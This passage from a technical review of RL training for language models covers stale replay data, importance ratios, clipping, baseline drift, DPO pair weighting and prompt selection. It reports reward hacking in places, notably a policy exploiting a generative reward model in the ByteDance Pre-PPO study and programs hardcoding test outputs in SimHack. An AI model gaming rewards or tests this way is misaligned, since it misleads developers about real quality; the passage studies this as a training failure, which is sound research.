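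Collapse is the only one of the three in which stale data make the policy lose what it had already learned. A saved copy of the policy from before the drop limits the loss, and a lower learning rate can prevent the collapse. The clear cases all come from training with checkers. With a learned reward model, a collapse would be harder to attribute to stale data, because over-optimisation can lower the true quality of responses even when the policy trains only on fresh ones.

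Short experiments cannot distinguish a stable setting from one that collapses later. The Llama runs with S = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ collapsed at update 320. If Song and colleagues had stopped them after 256 updates, the length of the summarisation runs, they would have recorded that setting as stable.

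## Why does reusing old responses hurt?

Reusing old responses hurts training in several ways, some much better tested than others. The best evidence is for a bias in the gradient, which grows as the policy moves away from the version that generated the responses. Correcting part of this bias kept some runs from collapsing. Researchers have also tested overfitting to an early batch directly, though in an extreme setting. DPO also wastes computation on pairs the model has already learned and gives heavy weight to mislabelled ones, but this is inferred from its formula rather than shown by an experiment.

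### An average over the wrong responses

Take a single prompt and ignore the KL penalty. The policy's expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. Training follows the gradient of that sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

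The last step works because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The result is called the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response y more probable. In practice, the policy generates some responses, and the update raises the probability of each one in proportion to its reward.

If all the rewards are positive, the update pushes up every response, including the poor ones. This still works because probabilities add up to 1, so responses that are pushed up more can gain probability while the others lose it. But the better responses only gain reliably if each response appears in the training data as often as the current policy would produce it, and in a store of old responses those frequencies are wrong.

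Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.8. The old policy gave each of them half the time, and the current policy gives A 90% of the time. Let the policy have one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of A. Each copy of A then pushes the parameter by +0.1 times its reward, and each copy of B by −0.9 times its reward. (B pushes harder because it is now the unlikely response.)

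With fresh responses, the average is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.018, a gentle push towards A. With the stored responses, it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.31, a strong push towards B, the worse response. This happens even though all the rewards are correct, because B appears five times as often in the stored responses as it would in fresh ones.

The size of this error depends on how much the probabilities have changed, which isn't quite the same as the age of the data. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out that the policy may be updated several times while a long response is being written, yet still give the opening words about the same probability as before. On average, though, age did matter. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, early learning was slower when they allowed older responses,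 and slowest when they allowed responses up to 8 updates old.

### The correction and its price

There is an exact remedy for the wrong frequencies, which is to multiply each stored response by its importance ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

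When the left side is written out as a sum, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ appears once as a frequency and once as a divisor, so it cancels. In the example, A gets a weight of 1.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and the average is exactly 0.018. The old policy must have given nonzero probability to every response the current one might produce, because reweighting can't make up for a response that is missing from the store.

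The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 300 tokens has become 1% more probable, the response's ratio is 1.01 to the power of 300, or about 20. If each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.05. So two responses can differ 400-fold in weight even though the two policies give each token nearly the same probability.

Because of this, a few responses dominate the average. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a change of roughly 10%). Over 300 tokens, the median response has a weight of about 0.2, and 1,000 stored responses give an estimate about as noisy as 50 fresh ones. At 1,000 tokens, matching one fresh response takes about 22,000 stored ones.

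Developers therefore usually apply the ratio token by token and cap it. A token's own ratio corrects for how often the old policy chose that token at that point, but not for how often the old policy reached that point or how it finished the response, and the reward depends on both. Capping adds a further error. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains that any limit on the ratio makes the estimate less noisy but biased again.

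### What clipping lets through

PPO's clipping is a limit of this kind, and it treats stale tokens very unevenly. When clipping is inactive, a token's gradient is the importance ratio times the advantage times the direction that makes the token more probable. When clipping is active, the gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2, there are six cases:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
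|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | raises the token, at less than 0.8 of normal strength | raises the token | no gradient |
| Negative | no gradient | lowers the token | lowers the token, with strength that grows with the ratio |

When a stale token gives no gradient, the policy still has to process the response, so replaying it uses computation without training the policy on that token.

If a token with a positive advantage has become much less probable, the update still raises its probability, but only weakly. In *RePO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply a clipped objective to stored responses to mathematics problems with known answers. They argue that this weighting stops old samples from reversing the policy's progress, because samples the current policy would rarely produce contribute little.

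That argument doesn't cover the bottom right-hand case, where a token has a negative advantage and has become much more probable. For example, the old policy might have given a token a probability of 0.01, sampled it, and produced a response that failed. Other responses have since shown that the token is a good choice there, and training has raised its probability to 0.5. The ratio is now 50, so the old failure pushes the token's probability down with 50 times the weight of a fresh response with the same advantage. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the old probability, so it can reach at most 2.5 for a token that once had a probability of 0.4, but it has no practical limit for tokens that used to be rare.

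Clipping may still be enough to prevent collapse in some runs. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a number puzzle with an automatic checker, and updated the copy that generated responses only every 64 steps. Neither PPO nor DAPO collapsed. Both did collapse when the mismatch came from rounding the copy's numbers or adding noise to its weights. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to clipping being designed for changes caused by training. But the GRPO runs that Song and colleagues saw collapse also used responses from an outdated copy, even though GRPO clips too.

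### A harmless baseline becomes a push

Most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt. With fresh responses, this makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Subtracting a constant $b$ adds $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ to the expected gradient, and that average is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. The sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

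With stored responses, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is no longer zero, because the old policy supplies the frequencies. Marek and Ryabinin split the resulting update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here R is the reward or advantage, s is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and $\bar s$ is the average of s over the old policy's choices. The signal depends on which choice led to which reward. The drift depends only on the average reward. It moves the policy towards the old one when that average is positive and away when it is negative.

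In the example with A and B, $\bar s$ is −0.4 and the average reward is 0.9, so the drift is −0.36 and the signal is +0.05. The harmful push towards B came entirely from the drift, while the signal pointed weakly towards A. A baseline of 0.9 adds a push of +0.36 away from the old policy, which exactly cancels the drift and leaves only the signal. But the signal from the stored responses stays at 0.05 as A becomes more probable, while the true gradient shrinks. By the time A reaches 99%, the true gradient is only 0.002, so the stored responses push about 25 times too hard.

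The cancellation is exact only because each response in the example is a single choice. A real response consists of many choices, and one baseline per prompt can't be right for all of them. Suppose the old policy solved a problem half the time, and one of its responses has reached a point from which the old policy would succeed 90% of the time. The average advantage from there on is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the update trains the new policy to imitate whatever the old one wrote next, including words that made no difference to the answer. After a serious mistake, the average advantage is negative, and the update pushes the new policy away from whatever the old one wrote next, whether or not it affected the answer.

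*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes the same distinction. Subtracting the group average removes the drift when each response has one importance ratio, but some bias generally remains when each token has its own ratio with a limit on its size. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) show that using a baseline lower than the group average has the same effect as adding a term that trains the model to imitate the old policy.

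Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts $\bar s$ at every token, which removes the drift without using importance ratios. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with mathematics problems, very coarsely rounding the numbers in the copy that generated responses. Training accuracy reached 30% with score centering and 12% with capped importance ratios, while every other method ended below 5%. This is good evidence that drift can ruin a training run, although the mismatch came from rounding rather than stale data. In the Countdown test with 64 steps between refreshes, score centering worked best when combined with capped or masked ratios. Stale data evidently cause drift and also distort the signal, which still reflects the old policy's frequencies.

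### Replaying a whole run

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when all the data are old. The researchers saved every response from a training run and used them to train the same starting model again. The original run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1,000 steps, with 16 responses to each of 256 mathematics problems per step. An automatic checker gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm was MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by a prompt's success rate instead of the standard deviation of its rewards.

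The second run used the same batches in the same order, with the same rewards and settings. If computers carried out every update identically, it would have reproduced the first run exactly. Instead, accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems, rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100. With token-level importance ratios capped at 2, the second run's accuracy roughly matched the first's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

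Sheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the baseline. Write $\pi_t$ for the policy that generated a batch, $\hat\pi_t$ for the policy now training on it, and $\pi_t^+$ for the distribution of $\pi_t$'s correct responses. For a prompt with success rate p, the update increases

$$w\,p\,\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^+\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\big],$$

where w is the weight that the algorithm gives the prompt. The first term draws the new policy towards the old one's successes. The second comes from the baseline and drives it away from the old policy as a whole. While the two policies are identical the second term has no gradient, but once a rounding error separates them, each update can widen the gap. Nothing in the objective stops this, because the policy can always make old failures still less probable, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows for a simpler algorithm.

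In a smaller experiment with SmolLM2-360M on grade-school mathematics, the KL divergence between the two policies grew by several orders of magnitude as accuracy collapsed. Score centering reduced the divergence, but even when it was combined with importance ratios, the policy trained on replayed responses eventually fell behind.

The researchers then dropped the rewards and trained the starting model to imitate every saved response, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order, a method called maximum-likelihood replay. Its loss falls as the KL divergence from the old policy falls, so training moves the new policy toward the old one, whereas the baseline moves it away. On four tests of mathematics, science and logic puzzles, the imitating policy's scores differed from the original run's by an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points over the course of training. On the logic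 puzzles, it finished 0.3 points from the original run, compared with 71.9 for the untrained model.

The saved responses therefore contained almost everything the original policy had learned, and the collapse came from the way the update used them. Imitating wrong answers along with right ones works here because the proportion of right answers rises from batch to batch. For the same reason, the policy ends up close to the version of the original policy that generated its latest batch. When the batches were replayed in reverse order, MATH-500 accuracy rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the batches got older. Shuffling the batches gave a result between those of the original and reverse orders. Adding this kind of imitation to an ongoing run would probably keep the policy stable but also keep it close to its earlier versions.

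The case against the baseline rests on a formula that describes an average over many responses, and Sheng and colleagues did not report a language-model replay experiment that removed only the baseline. Marek and Ryabinin ran a similar test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with responses from a slightly altered copy whose weights never changed. Training was stable with plain rewards of 1 and 0, where a failure has no effect, and unstable with centred rewards, where a failure counts as negative. When the copy received new weights after every step, the result reversed, and centred rewards were the most stable. A learner that imitates a fixed copy eventually settles, but a copy that keeps inheriting the learner's errors keeps changing what the learner imitates. A buffer of recent rollouts falls between these two cases.

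The collapse isn't inevitable. Sheng and colleagues also trained an image classifier with MaxRL and replayed its saved guesses, using the original update with its baseline. The replay run finished within 0.6 percentage points of the original run. A guess at an image's label is a single choice, so one baseline per image can cancel the drift, as in the example with A and B. The theory would predict this result, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

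### Why did ordered replay work at DeepMind?

Tang and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of a policy on an earlier run's data in the original order, and got nearly the same policy. Two differences may explain why their replay worked and the MaxRL replay failed.

The first factor is numerical precision. The two DeepMind runs stayed so close together that the second policy was hardly ever trained on off-policy data, and losing one or two batches was enough to make them diverge. Sheng and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 6,144 tokens, where small numerical differences have far more chances to build up.

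The loss also differed. DeepMind used IPO, whose gradient changes sign if the policy overshoots the target gap between two responses, bringing it back. In MaxRL, the stored advantage stays the same however far the policy has moved, and it can be very large. If one response out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 15 and the others each have an advantage of −1, so a small error on a hard problem has a big effect.

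Precision probably matters more, since the run with the missing batches failed even with the IPO loss, but neither group tested this. A fair comparison would disturb the weights by the same amount, then train with each loss on the same replayed responses.

### Errors that point the same way

A single biased update does little damage, but a run collapses when many updates err in the same direction. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with responses that were always 8, 16 or 32 updates old, and comparing the direction of each gradient with the one before.

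Successive gradients were almost unrelated with fresh data but often pointed in similar directions with stale data, so the policy kept moving the same way before new responses could show that it had gone too far. At a lag of 8, the similarity between gradients jumped around step 180 and the run collapsed around step 220. At a lag of 16, the jump came around step 80 and the collapse around step 150. At a lag of 32, the run collapsed around step 130.

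This only partly agrees with Song and colleagues, who found that greater staleness did not make collapse happen sooner and that gradient similarity gave little warning near the stability boundary. The results may differ because Song and colleagues' data aged and was renewed in a cycle, whereas Xu and colleagues kept the lag constant.

To test whether alignment between consecutive gradients was a cause of instability, Xu and colleagues shrank the part of each gradient that repeated the previous one, and training stayed stable even with very stale data. But their method also skips an update when the two gradients are too similar. Smaller or fewer steps would make training more stable anyway, so the experiment supports their explanation but doesn't show that reducing the alignment itself stabilized training.

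### What DPO does with an old pair

DPO has no stored advantage that can go out of date. It works out how hard to push each time it sees a pair, from the current policy's probabilities. Call the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss the scaled margin:

$$z=\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,].$$

It is positive when training has moved the policy towards the labelled preference. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so each pair's weight in the update is σ(−z):

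| Scaled margin | Weight |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.02 |

At a margin of +4, a hundred replayed pairs change the model about as much as four new ones, but take as much computation as a hundred new ones. Small changes in token probabilities can produce this margin. With β = 0.1 and responses of 300 tokens, the margin reaches +4 when each token of the preferred response becomes about 7% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 7% less.

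Replaying a learned pair is mostly wasteful, but replaying a mislabelled one is more dangerous. If the policy has learned from many other examples that polite emails are better, a pair that wrongly prefers a rude email can have a margin of −4. Its weight is then 0.98, about 55 times that of a correct pair at +4. Every replay repeats this nearly full-strength update, and the weight falls only once the policy has begun to learn the mistake. A large weight doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the loss gives the same weight to a correct pair with the same margin that the policy has yet to learn, and there the larger update is useful.

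Wrong labels like this are common in human feedback, given that InstructGPT's labellers agreed on fewer than three-quarters of comparisons. But the weights only show how strongly each pair affects the policy update. Measuring the harm would require adding wrong labels deliberately and varying how often the policy trains on them.

### Overfitting to the first batch

Repetition could hurt even if the policy's probabilities stayed close to those in the data, because a network that trains too much on its first examples may become worse at learning from later ones. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this primacy bias. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in language models in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*.

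In one experiment, researchers used DPO to train two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs for mathematics. One copy trained on the data normally, while the other trained on one small batch 200 times before training normally on the rest. The second copy never caught up with the first in mathematics. If the repeated batch had only biased the gradient, the harm should have faded once training moved on to other data, so the lasting gap points to a separate cause. But 200 passes is far more than any sensible replay scheme would use, and the second copy might have recovered with more data.

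One proposed remedy, LoRR, trains on each batch of prompts three times. Before each pass, it partly undoes the earlier training by averaging some of the network's weights with their original values, in equal parts by default. It also adds a loss that trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses. Each pass mixes stored pairs with new ones that the policy generates and a learned reward model ranks. Stored pairs make up about five-sixths of the mix in the first pass and about half in the third.

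Averaged over six mathematics tests, the Llama model scored 26.1% with ordinary DPO, 27.2% with three rounds of fresh data and no resets, and 28.4% with LoRR. To see what the reset itself contributes, the more useful comparison is between LoRR with and without it:

| Share of trained weights kept at each reset | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reset) | 41.7% | 36.1% |
| 75% | 43.6% | 36.1% |
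| 50% | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| 0% | 38.3% | 35.3% |

A partial reset raised scores by up to 2 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. A stronger KL penalty had much of the same effect. On a Qwen model, it raised ordinary DPO from 37.1% to 39.6%, while LoRR scored 39.9%. Elsewhere in the same paper, LoRR scores only 37.95% on that model.

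Measurements inside the networks fit the loss-of-flexibility explanation somewhat better. In the Llama model, the share of neurons that hardly responded to differences in the input rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps of ordinary DPO. Under LoRR, it ended at 17%. The weights had moved the same distance from their starting values in both cases, so LoRR's lower share wasn't simply due to less training.

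Two, three or five passes over each batch all worked better than one, but performance dropped with ten passes despite the resets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the limit on passes is lower outside mathematics, where rewards are more ambiguous and a policy trained repeatedly on the same data would start to fit errors in the rewards.

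## Does it help to favour prompts with low rewards?

A developer can avoid stale responses by storing only the prompts and having the current policy answer them again, but must then choose which prompts to reuse. For training with learned rewards, the main evidence for reusing low-scoring prompts is a ByteDance study that found a gain of about one point. In mathematics, where a checker supplies the reward, prompts that the policy sometimes solves have worked better than the hardest ones. With preference pairs, an elaborate selection rule mostly did no better than random selection.

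### Fresh responses to the same few prompts

Generating fresh responses to reused prompts removes the bias that old responses add to the gradient. But the training objective is an average over all the prompts in the dataset, and reusing some prompts gives them more weight. If a few hundred prompts fill most of every batch, the policy learns to earn rewards on those prompts, perhaps by memorising answers. With a learned reward model, the policy also gets many more chances to find a flaw in how that model scores those answers.

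In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on small sets of computer-generated puzzles. A checker supplied most of the reward, with small adjustments for format and length. On 100 easy counting problems, the reward on held-out problems rose to 0.89 by step 150, then fell to 0.59 by step 300, while the gradients spiked to more than 850 times their usual size. The final policy solved 21.9% of the test problems, down from 31.3% before training. With 100 problems of mixed difficulty, training stayed stable and test accuracy reached 44.2% (elsewhere the paper gives 50%). Doubling the number of easy problems to 200 also prevented the collapse. The collapse happened with entirely fresh responses, though it could be partly bad luck because each setting had only one run.

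### How Pre-PPO chooses prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe Pre-PPO, a prompt selection method they developed at ByteDance after adding more prompts failed to improve a model. They used PPO to train policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The reward came partly from automatic checks, such as running the policy's code, and partly from a generative reward model, a language model trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The generative reward model compared the policy's response with a reference and gave a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model picked the best of several responses from the policy before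 reinforcement learning, and this became the reference.

In the first trial, the researchers added 5 million new prompts to their original 1 million. The smaller policy scored 37.7 on their test set, the same as with the original prompts alone. Performance peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

About 90% of the new prompts had scores above 0.5, so the policy appeared to beat the reference nine times out of ten. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy had picked up patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, and the higher the score, the more frequent and severe this reward hacking was. They therefore chose the prompts at the other end of the scale:

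1. The 25-billion-parameter policy answers the candidate prompts, and the generative reward model scores the answers.
2. The researchers normalise the scores within each domain. If creative writing averaged 0.8 and mathematics 0.55, for example, a single cut-off for all prompts would select mostly mathematics.
3. They keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about half a million.
4. They add these to the original million.
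5. They train the policy again on the combined set, with new responses throughout.

The researchers selected the prompts only once and did not score them again as the policy improved. To save computation, they trained the 150-billion-parameter policy with the list they had made using the smaller one.

On the smaller policy, the runs with Pre-PPO and with the original prompts performed similarly for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the run with the original prompts stopped improving, while the Pre-PPO run improved until step 4,000. This fits the researchers' explanation, since reward hacking tends to appear late in training.

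The cleanest measurement of the final gain is for the larger policy on the harder of two test sets:

| Skill | Original prompts | With Pre-PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 28.0 | 30.8 | +2.8 |
| Logical reasoning | 29.5 | 31.3 | +1.8 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | +1.0 |
| Language processing | 29.5 | 32.3 | +2.8 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 35.0 | 37.9 | +2.9 |
| Knowledge | 45.6 | 45.7 | +0.1 |
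| Instruction following | 36.3 | 35.9 | −0.4 |
| Contextual understanding | 36.8 | 36.1 | −0.7 |
| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | +1.1 |

(The last column subtracts one score from the other, because several of the differences printed in the paper do not match its own scores.)

Most of the paper's other results combine Pre-PPO with training on coding and mathematics first. Together the two changes brought the overall score to 35.4. Human evaluators also scored the combination higher, at 67.6 against 64.4 for the baseline (p = 0.01), but among the separate skills only the gain in STEM was statistically significant. They did not judge Pre-PPO on its own, so the claim that favouring low-scoring prompts leads to responses that people prefer is still untested.

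The study also reports no run on a random tenth of the new prompts, which would have shown how much the low scores mattered. Performance dropped when the researchers kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. They conclude that good prompts are scarce, which may be right. But the original prompts' share of the training data also fell, from two-thirds at 10% to half at 20% and 29% at 50%. If the original prompts were better, adding more new ones would have lowered performance however they were chosen.

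### Hard prompt, bad prompt or bad score?

A low score can mean that a prompt is difficult and the policy has something to learn from it. It can also mean that the prompt is garbled, lacks necessary information or has a wrong reference answer, in which case the policy can keep failing without learning anything useful. Or the reward model may have scored a good response too low.

Selecting by score makes the last problem worse. If a reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, the overrated ones concentrate at the top of a ranking and the underrated ones at the bottom. Pre-PPO removes the overrated group and keeps the underrated one. If the reward model gives low scores to correct answers to a prompt, training on that prompt moves the policy towards whatever answers score higher.

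A prompt's average score is only indirect evidence of how well the reward model ranks the responses to it. PPO and GRPO both subtract a baseline, so the policy learns from which responses to a prompt score higher than others. A reward model can rank those responses correctly or badly whether its scores are low or high.

Shen and colleagues did little to separate these cases. Normalising scores within each domain prevents a harshly scored domain from dominating the selection, but it can't identify a bad prompt within a domain. They describe reading high-scoring responses for signs of reward hacking, but they don't describe a similar check of the low-scoring prompts they kept.

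The researchers analysed the prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded. They collected five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, meaning how much one text has to change to become the other. Pre-PPO had excluded creative writing and role-play prompts whose responses differed greatly, and mathematics and logic prompts whose responses differed only slightly. When the researchers put the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back, overall performance improved marginally.

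So the rule discarded some useful mathematics prompts, and its benefit probably came from removing writing prompts on which the reward model was easy to exploit. Shen and colleagues suspect that learning crude differences between responses early makes it harder to learn fine ones later. If so, selecting low-scoring prompts may have helped mainly by excluding high-scoring ones.

Other researchers favour prompts with high rewards. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) describes a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences, or RIP, in which a model answers each prompt several times and a reward model scores the answers. RIP keeps the prompts whose lowest score is high, on the view that a poor answer is a sign of a poor prompt. *CoT-Self-Instruct* applies this to prompts written by a language model, which probably include more defective ones than ByteDance's collection. The researchers also found that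 a single threshold shifted the mix of topics, a problem that Pre-PPO addresses with normalisation. They solved it by generating several prompts from the same examples and keeping the best.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) adds a reason to prefer better prompts when training on preference pairs. A clear prompt raises the quality of even the worst responses, which narrows the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Since DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already tells apart easily, the policy can learn more from a close pair.

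Developers could combine the two approaches by first removing defective prompts and then looking for difficult ones. To tell them apart, they could try other models, since a prompt is probably sound if a stronger model scores well on it. Bauer and colleagues similarly graded their puzzles by how many of ten models solved each one. But some low rewards have other causes. On their graph puzzles, the mixed set worked less well than the easy one, largely because the policy ran out of tokens on large graphs before it could answer. Between 67% and 73% of its responses to the mixed set contained no answer that the checker could read.

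A prompt's difficulty doesn't matter if the reward model can't judge the responses to it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe that uses an open reward model, found instruction-following and agentic prompts unsuitable for RLHF because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response satisfied complex constraints.

A score measured before training can also miss prompts on which reward hacking is still rare. In one coding environment in *SimHack* (2026), where tests supply the reward, many early programs were wrong but still passed the example tests. Far fewer had the expected outputs written directly into the code, yet this kind of hardcoding came to dominate training. The researchers could not use the initial frequency of reward hacking to identify the prompts that would spread it.

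### Why equal rewards give GRPO no gradient

With a checker, there is a simple argument against choosing the prompts with the lowest rewards. GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, so it needs some to succeed and others to fail. Suppose that the policy answers a problem eight times, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

| Correct answers | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
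|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

In the first row, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small number to it, so the division still gives zero. The update multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, and eight responses that took time to generate contribute nothing. The same happens when all eight are correct. (A KL penalty, if there is one, still has a gradient.)

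*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls such groups silent. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G responses include both correct and wrong ones is

$$U(p)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight responses, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect ones is 99% if the policy solves the problem with probability p = 0.5, 57% at 0.1, 34% at 0.05 and only 8% at 0.01. The chance is the same for p and 1 − p, so a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time is as likely to be wasted as one that it solves 5% of the time.

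How strongly a developer should prefer problems of medium difficulty depends on the version of GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. In the table, the squared advantages add up to 7 in both mixed groups, so the signal by this measure depends only on the chance of getting a mixed group. A problem with p = 0.1 provides on average 57% as much as one with p = 0.5. Many recent versions leave out the division. For these, *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the expected squared length of the gradient is proportional to p(1−p). By that measure, the problem with p = 0.1 provides only 36% as much signal as the one with p = 0.5.

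The squared length of a gradient estimate is an imperfect measure of its usefulness, because it includes noise as well as signal. A rare success on a hard problem may also improve the policy more than another success on a familiar one.

The argument is weaker for human feedback. A learned reward model rarely gives eight responses exactly the same score, so even a prompt with uniformly bad responses produces a gradient, and the computation spent on it isn't wasted. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so differences within a range of 0.10 to 0.12 affect the update as much as the difference between right and wrong answers would. These small differences may be little more than reward model errors, in which case the prompt trains the policy on noise.

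### Choosing prompts of medium difficulty

Experiments on maths problems with automatically checked answers mostly support the argument. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO runs on a full dataset with runs on only its medium or hard problems. Training on the medium problems raised average accuracy by 0.45 to 0.96 points across three models, while training on the hard problems lowered it by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. The researchers attribute the drop to weak or misleading signals from problems the policy never solves.

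This need not contradict the ByteDance result. There, 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the cutoff for the lowest tenth was roughly the score at which the policy's responses were as good as the references (leaving aside the normalisation). If a policy does well on almost everything, its lowest-scoring prompts can be of medium difficulty. The two rules select different prompts when many prompts are too hard for the policy.

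*Prompt replay* applies the medium-difficulty rule during training. In the main experiments, it stored only prompts the policy had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Up to 24 of the 32 prompts in a batch could be repeats, and a prompt could be reused 15 times, with ten steps between uses. With 16 responses per use, including the first, one prompt could account for 256 responses.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B improved faster at first with replay than with ordinary GRPO. The replay runs then levelled off and the baseline caught up. In two of the three comparisons, the researchers ran the baseline for longer, and it levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect that the policy overfitted to prompts they reused too often. They also note that a policy trained only on medium-difficulty prompts may lose the ability to solve easy ones and never learn to solve hard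 ones, so they mix in fresh prompts.

To test the overfitting explanation, the researchers varied the waiting time between 2 and 20 steps on a Qwen2.5-Math model and saw no difference. They then trained the same model on 32 prompts, repeated at every step, and it did at least as well as with 13,000. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random, so the researchers discarded the whole set of tests. The best waiting time and number of repeats are therefore unknown. Another limitation is that the main comparisons come from single runs.

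Sun and colleagues designed Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection (DOTS) to avoid relying on old success rates. At each selection, the current policy answers 256 randomly chosen questions, and a small network estimates the difficulty of every other question from its similarity to those. For example, if the policy always fails on a question about inverse trigonometric functions, the network predicts a high failure rate on similar questions. The predicted failure rates had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.78 with the real ones. DOTS favours questions with a predicted failure rate near one half.

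*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) supports using up-to-date estimates. Its method first picks prompts using past results and then checks them against the current policy. Most of the prompts it rejected at the second stage had become fairly easy.

Sun and colleagues combined DOTS with replay of recent responses. Half of each batch was new, and the other half came from a small buffer that held only groups with both right and wrong answers. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the method needed 13% to 57% fewer steps and 23% to 62% less time to match the accuracy GRPO reached after 60 steps. In separate tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the faster learning came from DOTS, while replay reduced the computation per step without lowering accuracy.

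The selection may also limit repetition by itself. As the policy learns a question, its failure rate on that question moves away from one half, and other questions replace it. This argument is sensible, but 60 steps is a short test of it, and *Prompt replay* also did best early on, with problems appearing only later. All six combinations used Qwen2.5 models, the family on which *Prompt replay* found its own tests unreliable. The comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same models is still informative, and each result averages three runs, but the size of the savings may not carry over to other models.

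*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) questions whether choosing medium-difficulty problems throughout a run, even with up-to-date estimates of difficulty, leads to the best final performance.

### Random choice is a strong competitor

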